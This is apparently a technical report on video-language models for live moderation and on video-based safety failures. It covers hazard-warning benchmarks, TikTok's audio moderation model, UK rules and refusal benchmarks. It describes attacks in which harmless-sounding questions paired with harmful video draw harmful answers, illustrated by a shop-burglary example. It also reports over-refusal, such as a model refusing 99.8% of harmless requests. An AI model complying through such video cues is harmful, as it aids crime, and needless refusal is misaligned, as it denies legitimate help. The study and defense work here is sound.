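The best recent evidence on whether models can judge live footage comes from a test on clips of road accidents and other hazards. Vasileva tested six current models in November 2026 on 925 real clips: 490 of road accidents, 176 of other hazards on the road and in everyday life, and 259 with no hazard. For each of 8,011 five-second windows of 31 frames, the models judged whether to issue a warning now and rated the risk on a five-level scale. Three people made the same judgments from the same frames for 150 of the hazard clips and 30 of the harmless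 ones.

The main measure is an AUC, the probability that a model rates the risk higher half a second after the hazard's start, as labeled in the dataset, than one second before it, with ties counting as half. The human raters scored 0.73 on average. The table's second column covers the clips that people also rated, and the others cover the full set. The last column shows warnings per hour of hazard-free footage, calculated as the warning rate per window multiplied by 720 windows an hour.

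| Model | AUC below people | Warned 1.5 s after the accident | Warned on hazard-free windows | Such warnings per stream-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.14 | 81% | 16% | 115 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.06 | 69% | 9% | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.06 | 77% | 7% | 50 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 0.14 | 69% | 9% | 65 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.18 | 81% | 13% | 94 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 0.18 | 40% | 4% | 29 |

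The hourly figures are only a rough guide to moderation. People also warned on 13% of the hazard-free windows they rated, perhaps because a careful driver has something to watch for in ordinary traffic. But the figures still show that a rate that seems tolerable in a short clip is far higher than a platform could handle.

Compared with people, some models warn too often before the hazard starts, and others warn too rarely just before the accident. One second before the labelled start of the hazard, people warned on 25% of clips, Opus 5.5 on 57% and GLM-5.3-Flash on 47%. Half a second before the accident, people warned on 84%, Kimi-K3.1-Pro on 59% and Nemotron on 19%. Lowering Nemotron's threshold wouldn't fix this, because its average risk rating just before the accident was also far below people's. The label isn't a perfect reference, because on 29% of the road-accident clips that people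 rated, most raters had already warned before the labelled start.

Vasileva also asked each model about 801 of the windows twice. GPT-6 Astra nearly always repeated its decision, while Nemotron and GLM-5.3-Flash changed theirs much more often. Requiring repeated alarms can filter out some of these random changes, but not mistakes that a model makes consistently.

To test whether the hazard caused the warnings, Vasileva edited the responsible road user out of 207 clips. A second edited version of each clip changed only that road user's colour, so comparing the two versions separates the effect of removing the hazard from the effect of editing. People checked the edits in a random sample of 100 clips. Where the road user was gone, removal lowered the warning rate half a second before impact by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. In the 19 clips where the removal had failed,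 the edit made no reliable difference.

The test also identifies models that warn without a good reason. On the 81 successful removals, Opus 5.5 still warned 25 times and GLM-5.3-Flash 31 times. A person who didn't know what had been removed warned only 6 times, usually because the camera car still swerved to avoid a vehicle that was no longer there. A developer of a live moderator could similarly remove a knife from a violent scene and check whether the alarm stops. If it doesn't, the model may be reacting to something else in the scene, such as a shouting crowd.

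The test uses road accidents as an imperfect stand-in for moderation. Accidents are sudden and physical, whereas a moderator also has to judge speech, intent and whether a fight is real. The models also judged each window without any history, so the test doesn't cover abuse that builds up over days.

### Carrying a summary forward

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test, did give models a memory. It tested 13 models on 481 videos of developing accidents and 259 harmless ones. The models received three-second windows of video that started every 0.3 seconds. After each window, the model updated a short summary, which it received with the next window.

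A warning counted as well timed if it came after the danger became visible and at least one second before the accident. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave some warning in time on 93.6% of the risky videos, but its first warning was well timed on only 30.8%. On 20.0%, the best result of any model, the first warning was well timed and also named the right danger. Gemini may have had an advantage, because it and another large model had helped choose the videos by rejecting those in which they classified the accident as unpredictable or unavoidable.

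Models that did better on the strictest measure also tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of 0.64. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models differ mostly in how readily they warn. The data fit that explanation, but the correlation across the 13 models leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

Claude Opus 4.7 did much better on everyday scenes than on driving scenes. In everyday scenes, its first warning was well timed on 56.2% of risky videos, and it warned on 22.7% of harmless ones. In driving scenes, those rates were 6.2% and 81.9%. Unlike a fall at home, which looks unusual, the seconds before a crash look much like normal traffic. A live moderator will probably have the same trouble with harm that resembles ordinary streaming, such as a beating on a channel known for rough pranks.

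Opus 4.7 averaged 38.9 false warnings per harmless driving clip, which suggests its errors are far from independent. Many of these warnings probably came from consecutive windows, so requiring two warnings in a row would remove few of them.

A memory can also slow the system down. The fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini, needed a median of 3.5 seconds per window. Without a memory, a system can process several windows in parallel, and each answer arrives about 3.5 seconds late. If each window requires the summary from the one before, the system has to process the windows one after another. With a new window every 3 seconds, it would be 10 minutes behind after an hour of video.

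Zhao and colleagues estimate that monitoring one camera for a day costs between $49 and $12,000 at May 2026 prices. The upper figure is for Opus 4.7 and equals $500 an hour. The estimate assumes one window every 3 seconds (28,800 a day), but the test used one every 0.3 seconds, which would cost ten times as much. A platform would therefore need a cheap filter to choose which streams a large model checks.

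These results provide little evidence about attacks or abuse, because Zhao and colleagues excluded deliberate stunts, staged crashes and any danger recognisable only from sound. The researchers also didn't run the models without the summary, so the test doesn't show whether the memory helped.

### What sound adds on a live platform

*From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published by TikTok, describes in unusual detail how the company built a moderation model that processes sound, frames and text together. TikTok uses the model to moderate uploads and live streams in more than 100 regions. The version compared with public models has only about 2 billion parameters, so it should need much less computing power to run on live footage than the large commercial models in the accident tests. The team found five kinds of failure during development.

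| Failure | How developers can recognise it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Data filters discard the hard cases | Rare languages, noisy sound and rare violations shrink or vanish from the training data | Compare the data before and after filtering, relax the filters and give rare cases more weight |
| Basic audio training stops too early | Errors are still falling when it ends | Continue until they level off, then move on to harder tasks |
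| The model learns only to transcribe | Transcripts improve, but answers about the sound get worse | Play the start of a passage and train the model to write the rest |
| Training on instructions weakens hearing | Answers improve, but transcripts get worse | Train the model to continue passages first |
| Better transcripts come with worse moderation | Moderation scores fall as transcription improves | Set minimum scores for each skill, then choose by moderation results |

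Developers can easily underestimate how much a quality filter changes the mix of training data. If 10% of the raw footage has noisy sound, and the filter keeps 5% of the noisy clips and 60% of the clean ones, noisy clips make up less than 1% of the training data. Giving the remaining noisy clips more weight can help, but if the filter removes every clip of some kind, the developer has to change the filter or collect more data.

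The fix for the fourth failure worked only partly. Training on instructions raised the model's score on a test of audio understanding from 34.2 to 71.0, but it also raised the transcription error rate from 29.3% to 34.9%. When the continuation training came first, the error rate was still 33.9%.

The fifth result is the most useful for anyone choosing a model. Ye and colleagues compared two mixtures of training data with the same total budget. The model trained on more transcription data had an error rate of 20.3%, against 29.9% for the one trained on more data for reasoning about sound. But the second model was better at detecting both sexual violations (0.565 against 0.459) and violent ones (0.580 against 0.517). These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure closely related to average precision.

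They also compared sound with transcripts directly, on about 45,500 samples for sexual violations and 117,400 for violent ones.

| What the model received | Sexual violations | Violent violations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and other text | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Sound and other text, main model unchanged | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Sound and other text, whole model trained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

A transcript loses sounds and tone, and it can make a joke look like a threat. The gain for sexual violations is large, but more than half of it came from training the whole model rather than from replacing the transcript with sound. For violence, replacing the transcript alone added only 0.003, and even the full gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

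Ye and colleagues don't report separate results for live streams, or how long the model takes to raise an alarm. Their test supports keeping the sound, but it doesn't show how well the model would work on a broadcast that lasts for days.

### Platform figures and rules for live streams

The figures that platforms publish show little about live moderation. In a report on moderation in Europe, which Ye and colleagues cite, TikTok lists about 112 million removals in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them without human review. TikTok says 97.6% of automated decisions were confirmed as correct. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 105 million automated removals, about 2.5 million would have been wrong. The figures cover all content, so they don't show how many live streams TikTok cut, how long harmful ones ran before being cut or how many cuts were mistakes.

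In June 2025, the UK regulator Ofcom proposed that every service with livestreaming should make reports of imminent physical harm stand out to its staff and have human moderators available at all times. According to the BBC's *Tech firms face demands to stop illegal content going viral*, the reporting rule would cover smaller sites as well as large ones if a single user can stream to many people and there may be a risk of illegal activity. In the example above, having moderators always available shortens the wait for a human response, so the system has less reason to cut streams on weak evidence.

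Campaigners objected to the wider package, which Open Rights Group's *The Online Safety Act is Coming for Livestreaming* called a new wave of censorship for video platforms. That criticism seems stronger against automatic detection than against having staff on duty to read reports. But a reporting rule works only if somebody reports the stream, and nobody did so during the Christchurch broadcast. Viewers who pay to watch humiliation may also be slow to report it. Graven's streams had a paying audience, and prosecutors said they had earned him about €265,000 since 2021.

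It isn't clear whether the livestreaming proposals became final. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), updated on 16 November 2026, announces decisions on the remaining proposals, including matching technology for known terrorist content, but its overview mentions no measure specific to livestreams. Such matching can block copies of attack footage afterwards, but not the live broadcast. A platform should check Ofcom's detailed tables of decisions before assuming that the livestreaming rules do or don't apply. The measures still have to go through Parliament.

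Ofcom had already decided on rules for crises. Digital Watch's *Ofcom confirms platform crisis protocols under UK Online Safety Act* reports that platforms should set up temporary response teams as soon as possible, record key decisions and review their response afterwards. Large platforms should also have a dedicated channel for the police. Ofcom defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation, which would probably include a broadcast like the one from Christchurch but not one man's mistreatment over 12 days. A platform therefore needs its own procedure for such prolonged mistreatment.

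Ofcom's *Behavioural Audit of Livestreaming Services* (2026) reports that the UK government has separately announced restrictions on livestreams for children. That August, Griffiths stressed in an open letter to platforms, *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance* (2026), that the government's plans for new child-safety measures don't suspend existing duties.

In France, Kick remains under formal investigation. Horváth reports that the authorities want to know what the platform knew about the broadcasts and when it could have intervened. Kick has since introduced age checks and more detailed content rules. To answer such questions, a platform has to record the time of every alarm and report, what the reviewer saw, and why it let the stream continue.

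## Getting a video-language model to refuse when the video carries the harm

A stranger might ask an assistant when the back entrance in a video tour of a shop is unguarded. The question mentions no crime and would be harmless if asked about most videos, but this video makes it a request for help with a burglary. An assistant that looks for danger mainly in the wording of the question will probably answer it.

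### What a good answer is

Refusing outright is only one good way to answer a request about a harmful video. The right answer depends on what the person wants and whether the system is acting as an assistant or a moderator.

| Request about the shop tour | Good answer |
|---|---|
| A stranger asks when the back entrance is unguarded | Refuse |
| Someone asks for a summary and the best moment to slip in unnoticed | Summarize the tour without the security details, and decline the rest |
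| The owner asks how to make the shop safer | Suggest repairs, such as locking the back door |
| A moderator asks whether the video could help a burglar | Name all three scenes with their times, and say what they reveal together |

An assistant usually can't check whether someone owns the shop, but in the third case it can largely avoid the problem by recommending repairs instead of giving a timetable of weaknesses.

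An automated moderator has to describe harm plainly, so it fails when its underlying model refuses. Some safety tests count such refusals as successes. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to describe pornographic, violent and hateful videos. Claude 4 Sonnet refused 73.9% of the time, and each refusal raised its safety score. A moderator built on that model would have no description of about three-quarters of those videos. It should send them to a person and never treat a refusal as a "harmless" label.

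### One video, two questions

*Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of this problem. It pairs each of 1,132 generated ten-second videos with two questions. One states a harmful aim openly, and the other sounds harmless but relies on the video for the harmful part. The paper tested 24 models, 7 of them commercial, with 16 frames per video. An automatic judge, which agreed with people 91% of the time, decided whether each answer was harmful.

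The average harmful-answer rate was 67.2% for the harmless-sounding questions and 39.1% for the openly harmful ones. The difference is 28.1 percentage points, not 28.1% as written in the paper. In relative terms, the rate was 72% higher for the harmless-sounding questions.

| Model | Openly harmful question | Harmless-sounding question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.3% |
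| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 25.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 77.7% | 84.5% |

All 24 models did worse with the harmless-sounding question. The rate roughly tripled for GPT-4o and Qwen-VL-Max, which refused most of the openly harmful requests, but rose little for LLaVA-Video-7B, which seldom refused anything. One would expect this if the models had learned to refuse mainly from harmful text. Larger models weren't safer. The rate for Qwen2.5-VL rose from 68.7% at 7 billion parameters to 74.0% at 72 billion.

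Some of these answers are not very alarming, since the benchmark counts legal, medical or financial advice as harmful if no qualified person has reviewed it. The models gave such advice in 80.2% of the harmless-sounding cases, but leaving out this category would lower the overall average only to about 66%.

Liu and colleagues also report that the rate of harmful answers is 8.6% higher for video than for still images. They don't specify in the main text whether this is a difference in percentage points or a relative increase, or which results they averaged. They probably mean percentage points, since they also write the 28.1-point difference as a percentage.

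They attribute the added risk to the sequence of events in a video, but their test varied the number of frames and never their order. They gave four models between 1 and 64 frames. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rate of harmful answers rose from 66.9% to 77.2% on harmless-sounding questions, and LLaVA-Video-72B's rose from 52.0% to 72.0% on openly harmful questions. The rates may have risen because the extra frames gave the models more material for a harmful answer.

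Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for that explanation in *From Evaluation to Defense*. They turned harmful still images into static videos and gave models 1 to 60 copies of the same frame. The number of copies barely affected safety. But when they replaced the middle frame of a real video with nine different frames, the harmful-answer rate of VideoLLaMA3-7B rose from 44.4% to 66.6%. When they combined the nine frames into a single picture, the rate was 56.2%. About half of the increase therefore appeared even when the model received only one image, and combining the frames also shrank each one.

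More frames make the model more likely to receive the harmful evidence in a longer video, but in these tests they also made harmful answers more common.

### Whether adding a video makes a model less safe

Two large studies seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues found a large loss of safety, while Wang and colleagues concluded that closed commercial models lose almost no safety.

Sun and colleagues' evidence comes from VideoSafetyEval, a set of 11,400 pairs of real videos and questions based on the safety rules of TikTok and YouTube. It has three equal parts: harmful videos with harmful questions, safe videos with harmful questions, and safe pairs for measuring needless refusal. The researchers gave 21 models the harmful questions from the first part, with and without the videos.

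Video reduced the models' share of safe answers by an average of 34.2% in relative terms. The average share fell 22.9 percentage points, from 69.5% to 46.6%. Commercial models also gave more harmful answers, with the rate rising from 1.6% to 27.0% for GPT-4o and from 0.5% to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For four open models, the published scores also allow a rough comparison between safe and harmful videos. The table gives harmful-answer rates.

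| Model | No video | Safe video | Harmful video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.9% | 33.3% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.9% | 40.4% | 46.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 11.8% | 65.3% | 68.8% |
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 10.7% | 78.5% | 81.6% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that harmful content in the video is the main threat. That fits the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but for the other three models most of the increase appears even with a safe video. The comparison is rough because the safe and harmful videos come with different questions, but it suggests that a relevant video can weaken refusal in some models even when the video is safe.

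Wang and colleagues based their reassuring conclusion on a different test, in which they paired 100 harmful text requests with blank videos. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet scored almost 97% on a combined measure of refusal and harmlessness. A blank video gives the model nothing to use in a harmful answer, and the results include no score for the same requests without a video. The test shows that these models still refuse harmful text when a video is attached, but it provides little evidence about how they respond when the video carries the harm.

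In another test, Wang and colleagues gave models 80 toxic passages to continue, each with a blank video, an unrelated one or a related one. Higher scores mean safer responses.

| Model | Blank video | Unrelated video | Related video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 83.3 | 93.1 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 84.9 | 93.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.6 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 91.0 | 77.5 |
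| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8 | 77.7 | 35.4 |

Related videos made most models less safe, including GPT-4o, so the two studies mostly agree when the video is related to the request. The loss isn't inevitable, though, since Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 3 points lower on safety with related videos than with unrelated ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored almost 9 points higher.

### Recognising the harm and helping anyway

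In *V-DEAL*, Zhang and colleagues found that a model can label a harmful video correctly and still give a harmful answer. They tested six models under four conditions, with eight frames per video. The table shows the average results.

| What the model received | Harmful answers | Refusals | Other safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful question, no video | 14.2% | 77.0% | 8.8% |
| Harmless-sounding question, no video | 12.4% | 41.5% | 46.2% |
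| Openly harmful question, harmful video | 35.8% | 53.1% | 11.1% |
| Harmless-sounding question, harmful video | 48.3% | 14.2% | 37.4% |

The refusals in the second row probably include many answers that only pointed out the missing video. The last two rows are more informative because they show that, with the same harmful videos, changing the question cut refusals by almost 40 points. Harmful answers rose by less, because many answers that weren't refusals were still safe. MiniCPM-V-4.5 was the only model that gave more harmful answers to the openly harmful questions.

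The models labelled the videos with high accuracy (81–96%), but the labels cover only four facts: whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, whether a weapon is visible, what physical contact occurs and how many people appear. A model could get all four right and still miss the harm. Accuracy can also look high when one answer is very common. The models were 96–98% accurate about weapons, but their F1 scores on this question, averaged over the possible answers, were only 73–81%.

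In a second, more convincing check, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models understood the harmful intent in 300 videos, and 89.9% of the answers at least partly matched a reference explanation. If that rate held for the whole test, the models misunderstood about 10% of the videos. Even if every misunderstanding had led to a harmful answer, the models would still have given harmful answers about videos they understood in about 38 of every 100 requests. Counting partial matches is generous, but poor understanding probably explains only a minority of these failures.

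### Refusal inside the model

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of refusal in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers. They collected examples of refusals and other answers from separate text and image tests. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated the average hidden state of each group and defined the refusal direction as

$$w^{\ell} = \frac{\mu^{\ell}_{\text{refusal}} - \mu^{\ell}_{\text{other}}}{\lVert \mu^{\ell}_{\text{refusal}} - \mu^{\ell}_{\text{other}} \rVert_2}$$

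where the two $\mu$ terms are the averages. The refusal score of a new input with hidden state $h^{\ell}$ is

$$s^{\ell} = h^{\ell} \cdot w^{\ell}$$

averaged over the four layers that best separate refusals from other answers.

For example, if hidden states had only two numbers, and the refusals averaged (4, 1) and the other answers (1, −3), the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). An input with the hidden state (2, 1) then scores 2.0, while one with (−1, 0) scores −0.6 and looks less like a refusal.

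In all six models, the average score for a harmful video with a harmless-sounding question was lower than for an openly harmful question, with or without the video. In four of the models, the score for the harmful video with the harmless-sounding question was higher than for that question alone. Harmful video thus seems to move these four models towards refusal, but less than harmful words do.

The direction does track refusal on videos. Zhang and colleagues used it to separate refusals from other answers and got an AUC between 0.85 and 0.96, better than almost all of the random directions they tried. But this is a correlation, and a low score may not cause the model to help. They read the hidden state at the last text token, which the wording of the question may strongly affect. That wording could lower the score and separately make the model more willing to answer.

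A causal test would keep the video and question the same, push the hidden state along the refusal direction, and count how many more harmful requests the model refused. The test would also need harmless requests, since the same push might make the model refuse everything. The score is a poor detector of harm because it tends to be low when the model should refuse but doesn't.

### Asking for the evidence before the decision

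A prompt can make a model that recognises the harm but doesn't act on it write down what it sees before deciding whether to answer. Zhang and colleagues told the models to summarize the visual evidence, consider it together with the question and refuse unsafe requests. On 2,510 harmful videos with harmless-sounding questions, the average harmful-answer rate was 0.80%, compared with 48.33% in the main test. Adding eight worked examples lowered the rate to 0.09%.

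On a separate benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful answers 0.14% of the time with the prompt, compared with 0.34% and 3.56% for two versions of an earlier safety-training method. A prompt that requires almost no resources can therefore do as well as training, at least on these short clips.

A general warning works much less well. Liu and colleagues told three models to check the input and reject dangerous content. The harmful-answer rate on harmless-sounding questions fell from 74.0% to 60.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 68.0% to 56.3% for InternVL2.5-78B, and only from 80.7% to 78.2% for LLaVA-OneVision-72B. This comparison is encouraging for the evidence-first prompt, but the two studies used different models. Zhang and colleagues' main results also don't include an equally strict prompt without the evidence step, so some of the gain may come from the stronger instruction to refuse.

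The prompt may also cause needless refusals. Without examples, five of the six models refused between 72% and 99% of the requests. With eight examples, InternVideo2.5 refused all 2,510. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused only 37% without examples and gave a safe answer to most of the rest. A safe answer would help someone who needs a summary for the police much more than a refusal would. These results all come from harmful videos, so a developer would need to test the prompt on harmless ones before using it.

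For the shop tour, the prompt also has to go beyond listing evidence, because a keypad, a shift change and a door all look harmless in a list. The assistant could work in four steps:

1. List what the video shows that bears on the request, with times.
2. State what the requested answer would let someone do, given that evidence.
3. Separate the parts of the request that are safe to answer.
4. Answer those parts and decline the rest, or refuse if there are none.

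The second step targets the failure to connect scenes, though step-by-step prompts have helped only modestly with that in short videos.

### Training a model to refuse

Safety training changes the model itself, so it doesn't depend on a prompt that a developer might leave out. Sun and colleagues built a method called VideoSafety-R1 and trained it on 46,000 examples made in the same way as their benchmark. It works in three stages:

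1. The researchers add a trainable "alarm token" to the video's tokens and another to the question's. The model learns to use each to classify its own part of the input as harmful or safe, while also learning to write good answers.
2. The model learns to reason in writing, label the video and the question separately, and then answer.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards correct labels and good answers.

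The reward in the third stage is

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{ROUGE}} + \gamma_1 r_v + \gamma_2 r_t$$

where $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards the required layout, $r_v$ and $r_t$ reward correct labels for the video and the text, and $r_{\text{ROUGE}}$ measures how closely the answer's wording matches a safe reference answer. The weight $\alpha$ is low if both labels are right, which leaves the model free to phrase its answer. If either is wrong, $\alpha$ rises and pulls the answer towards the reference.

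When both the video and the question were harmful, training cut the rate of harmful answers from 81.6% to 10.5% for VideoLLaMA3-2B and from 42.7% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VideoLLaMA3-2B's accuracy on ordinary video tasks fell by an average of 0.66%.

Most of this gain came from plain fine-tuning on the safety examples, without the more elaborate parts of the method. That alone brought VideoLLaMA3-2B down to 26.0%, which accounts for 56 of the 71 points. Some of the rest may come from the training and test videos sharing an origin, though the trained models also improved on three image tests.

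If the shop tour video is innocent and the question is polite, "safe" is the right label for each, even though the combination is dangerous. The rewards for these two separate labels don't teach the model to notice that danger. A third label for what the answer would make possible might help.

*SafeVid* (2025) used DPO, a simpler method that trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. This raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's average rate of safe answers from 54.0% to 96.4%. Training left the vision encoder unchanged, so the gain came from how the rest of the model used the encoder's output. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the models already extracted most of the information they needed to refuse.

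### The cost of needless refusal

A model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers, so a harmful-answer rate means little without the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Sun and colleagues measured both for several defences on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Defence | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 2.8% |
| Self-Reminder, a safety prompt | 34.8% | 0.0% |
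| MM-RLHF, preference training on images | 27.5% | 6.6% |
| SPA-VL, preference training on images | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| VideoSafety-R1 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| VLGuard, fine-tuning on images | 0.0% | 99.8% |

VLGuard would rank first on a test of harmful requests alone, but it made the model useless. VideoSafety-R1 has the best balance here between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, though it did worse on VideoLLaMA3-2B, where needless refusals rose from 0.7% to 13.4%.

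That increase is a serious drawback when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, training VideoLLaMA3-2B would prevent 71 harmful answers but cause about 1,260 more needless refusals. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B would prevent 38 harmful answers and reduce needless refusals by about 180.

The harmless requests in this test come with safe videos. Legitimate requests about harmful videos are a harder test, and the closest evidence comes from still images. Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, asked 18 models only to describe 1,200 pictures of text that asks for something harmful and 1,200 harmless counterparts. The ideal response, which the researchers call safe completion, describes the harmless parts, such as the background and layout, and warns about the rest without repeating it.

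| Model | Refused to describe a harmful picture | Safe completion | Refused to describe a harmless picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 14.5% | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.9% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 70.3% | 0.7% | 12.7% |

The refusal column includes partial refusals, so it overlaps with safe completion. GPT-5-Nano had the highest rate of safe completion, and most of its refusals were safe completions. GPT-4.1 refused far more often than GPT-5-Nano and almost never helped with the harmless part. Except for LLaMA-4-Scout, the models in the table hardly ever refused to describe a harmless picture, so a test on harmless material alone would not have revealed the problem.

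The low rates of safe completion overstate the danger, because transcribing a harmful request is much less dangerous than fulfilling it. For a moderator, a transcription is the right answer. The test also uses pictures of text, so it doesn't measure how a model would handle a victim's request about footage of a real assault. But it gives developers a good reason to score partial help separately from refusal and full compliance.

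### Refusal over a longer video

Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence on video length. The videos in their longest group run two to six minutes. The table shows harmful-answer rates before and after training with VideoSafety-R1.

| Model | Up to 1 minute | 1 to 2 minutes | 2 to 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 80.6% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| VideoLLaMA3-2B, trained | 10.9% | 10.1% | 8.6% |
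| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.9% | 50.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained | 8.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

The untrained models became less safe as the videos got longer, while the trained ones stayed about the same. This is encouraging, but an hour-long video is ten times as long as the longest of these, and the harmful part could be a much smaller share of it.

Wang and colleagues tested something closer to sparse harm by replacing 10–20% of each of 100 harmless videos with pornography, violence or hate speech. Claude 4 Sonnet refused 92% of the time and GPT-4o only 23%, but a separate model judged every answer from both to be safe. Refusal and safety are therefore different measurements, and a safe answer could also come from a model that never noticed the inserted material. In an hour of video, 10–20% is 6 to 12 minutes, so even this test gives little evidence of how a model would handle a ten-second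 beating.

In a long video, the frames used for the safety check may differ from those used for the answer, a problem that is easy to miss with short clips. Suppose an agentic assistant checks widely spaced frames of the shop tour and misses the back-door scene. If the user then asks about the back entrance, the assistant can search the timeline and load the footage around 52:00, which gives it what it needs to help a burglar after the safety check has ended. The assistant should therefore run a second check after gathering its evidence, using the same frames, sound and transcript as the answer.

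It should also judge each request together with the earlier conversation. Over a session, a user can learn about the alarm, the guards and the door from several answers, none of which reveals much alone. None of the tests described above measures refusal over a session like this or reports results for hour-long video.

They also leave out the leading commercial models of late 2026. Many of the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, so their harmful-answer rates are poor estimates for a system built today. A developer choosing a current model should check whether its system card, the safety report published with it, gives refusal rates for harmful videos paired with harmless-sounding questions. A low rate of harmful answers to text requests isn't enough, because GPT-4o gave harmful answers only 1.6% of the time before Sun and colleagues added the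 video.

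## Building a test and finding which step failed

No published test covers harm spread over an hour of video, so a developer has to build one. A system that misses 40% of harmful videos might need more frames, a different model or a clearer policy, and recall alone won't show which. To distinguish these causes, the test needs several versions of the same harm, each differing from another in one respect.

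### One event in several videos

The shop tour's three scenes don't establish whether the video is a burglary plan, so the test version needs a line that does. Suppose the narrator says at 58:00, "So now you know when to come." This could be an ordinary invitation to customers if heard alone, but after the scenes of the keypad, the shift change and the open door, it invites a burglary. The harmless version is identical except that the narrator says, "So now you know what to fix."

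The developer then places the four 10-second scenes in videos of different lengths.

| Version | Length | Scenes start at | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Scenes only | 40 s | 0:00, 0:10, 0:20, 0:30 | – | Baseline |
| B. Short | 5 min | 0:30, 1:30, 2:30, 3:30 | A | A little harmless footage |
| C. Long, close together | 60 min | 30:00, 31:00, 32:00, 33:00 | B | Length |
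| D. Long, early | 60 min | 2:00, 3:00, 4:00, 5:00 | C | Position |
| E. Long, far apart | 60 min | 4:00, 31:00, 52:00, 58:00 | C | Distance between scenes |
| F. Long, shifted | 60 min | 7 seconds later than in E | E | Where the sampled frames happen to land |

With 60 events, this makes 360 harmful videos and 360 harmless twins. The set should also include many hours of ordinary video and events with a single harmful scene.

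*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) describes a similar design for general questions. It replaced the frame at one of 11 positions in a long video with a picture and asked about the picture. The score of a small model that sampled 144 frames fell about 17 points as the video grew from 144 to 2,025 frames. Each video length had only about 33 pictures, so one answer changed the score by 3 points.

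That test counted only the pictures a model could answer questions about when it received them alone, which isolates the effect of length. A safety test should report this figure next to plain recall, because the figure alone leaves out every event the system misses even in the 40-second version, which are the failures to connect scenes.

The inserted scenes shouldn't stand out. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the largest Qwen3-VL model found a conspicuous inserted frame every time in videos of up to 30 minutes, and 99.5% of the time in videos of about two hours. A test that easy can't separate good systems from mediocre ones. *NeMo* (2025) instead takes the target clips and the footage around them from the same source, so they share people, places and filming style. For the shop tour, the rest of the hour should come from the same shop. Both twins also need the same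 cuts, or a system could pass by detecting the editing.

### Checking that the evidence is necessary

Related footage has its own risk, because another shot of the open door may appear elsewhere in the hour. In *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?*, Shu, De Min and colleagues (2026) took questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly on four benchmarks and deleted the passage of video marked as evidence. The model still got about 90% right, only slightly fewer than after deleting a random passage of the same length. Some answers were available elsewhere in the video, and others could be guessed from the question.

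The ReliaNeedle test inserts real clips into 725 unrelated videos, and people checked that only the inserted clip contained the answer to the question. Deleting that clip cut accuracy to below 30%, compared with 25% for guessing.

*Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) describes automatic filters for such questions. A model tries to answer each question without the video, then with the decisive passage cut out, and the filters discard the question if the model succeeds either time. A safety test can use both checks by giving a moderator only the title and description, and then the video without its decisive scenes.

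A third filter discards questions that the model can't answer even from the decisive passage alone. This would ruin a test of compositional harm, since it would remove all the cases in which the model fails to connect the scenes. People, rather than the model, should check whether the passage is enough to answer the question.

People need to review anything AI drafts. For *HarmVideoBench*, Wu and colleagues generated 5,344 candidate questions with the help of a model. Reviewers kept 4,137 and substantially rewrote 44% of those. Wu and colleagues suggest adding hard harmless cases, such as documentaries about hate speech, to measure false alarms.

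### Labelling the parts and the whole

The label depends on how much of the video people judge at once. For *VidHarm* (2021), professionals rated 3,589 ten-second clips from 351 film trailers. The paper compares the highest clip rating in each trailer with the rating of the whole trailer.

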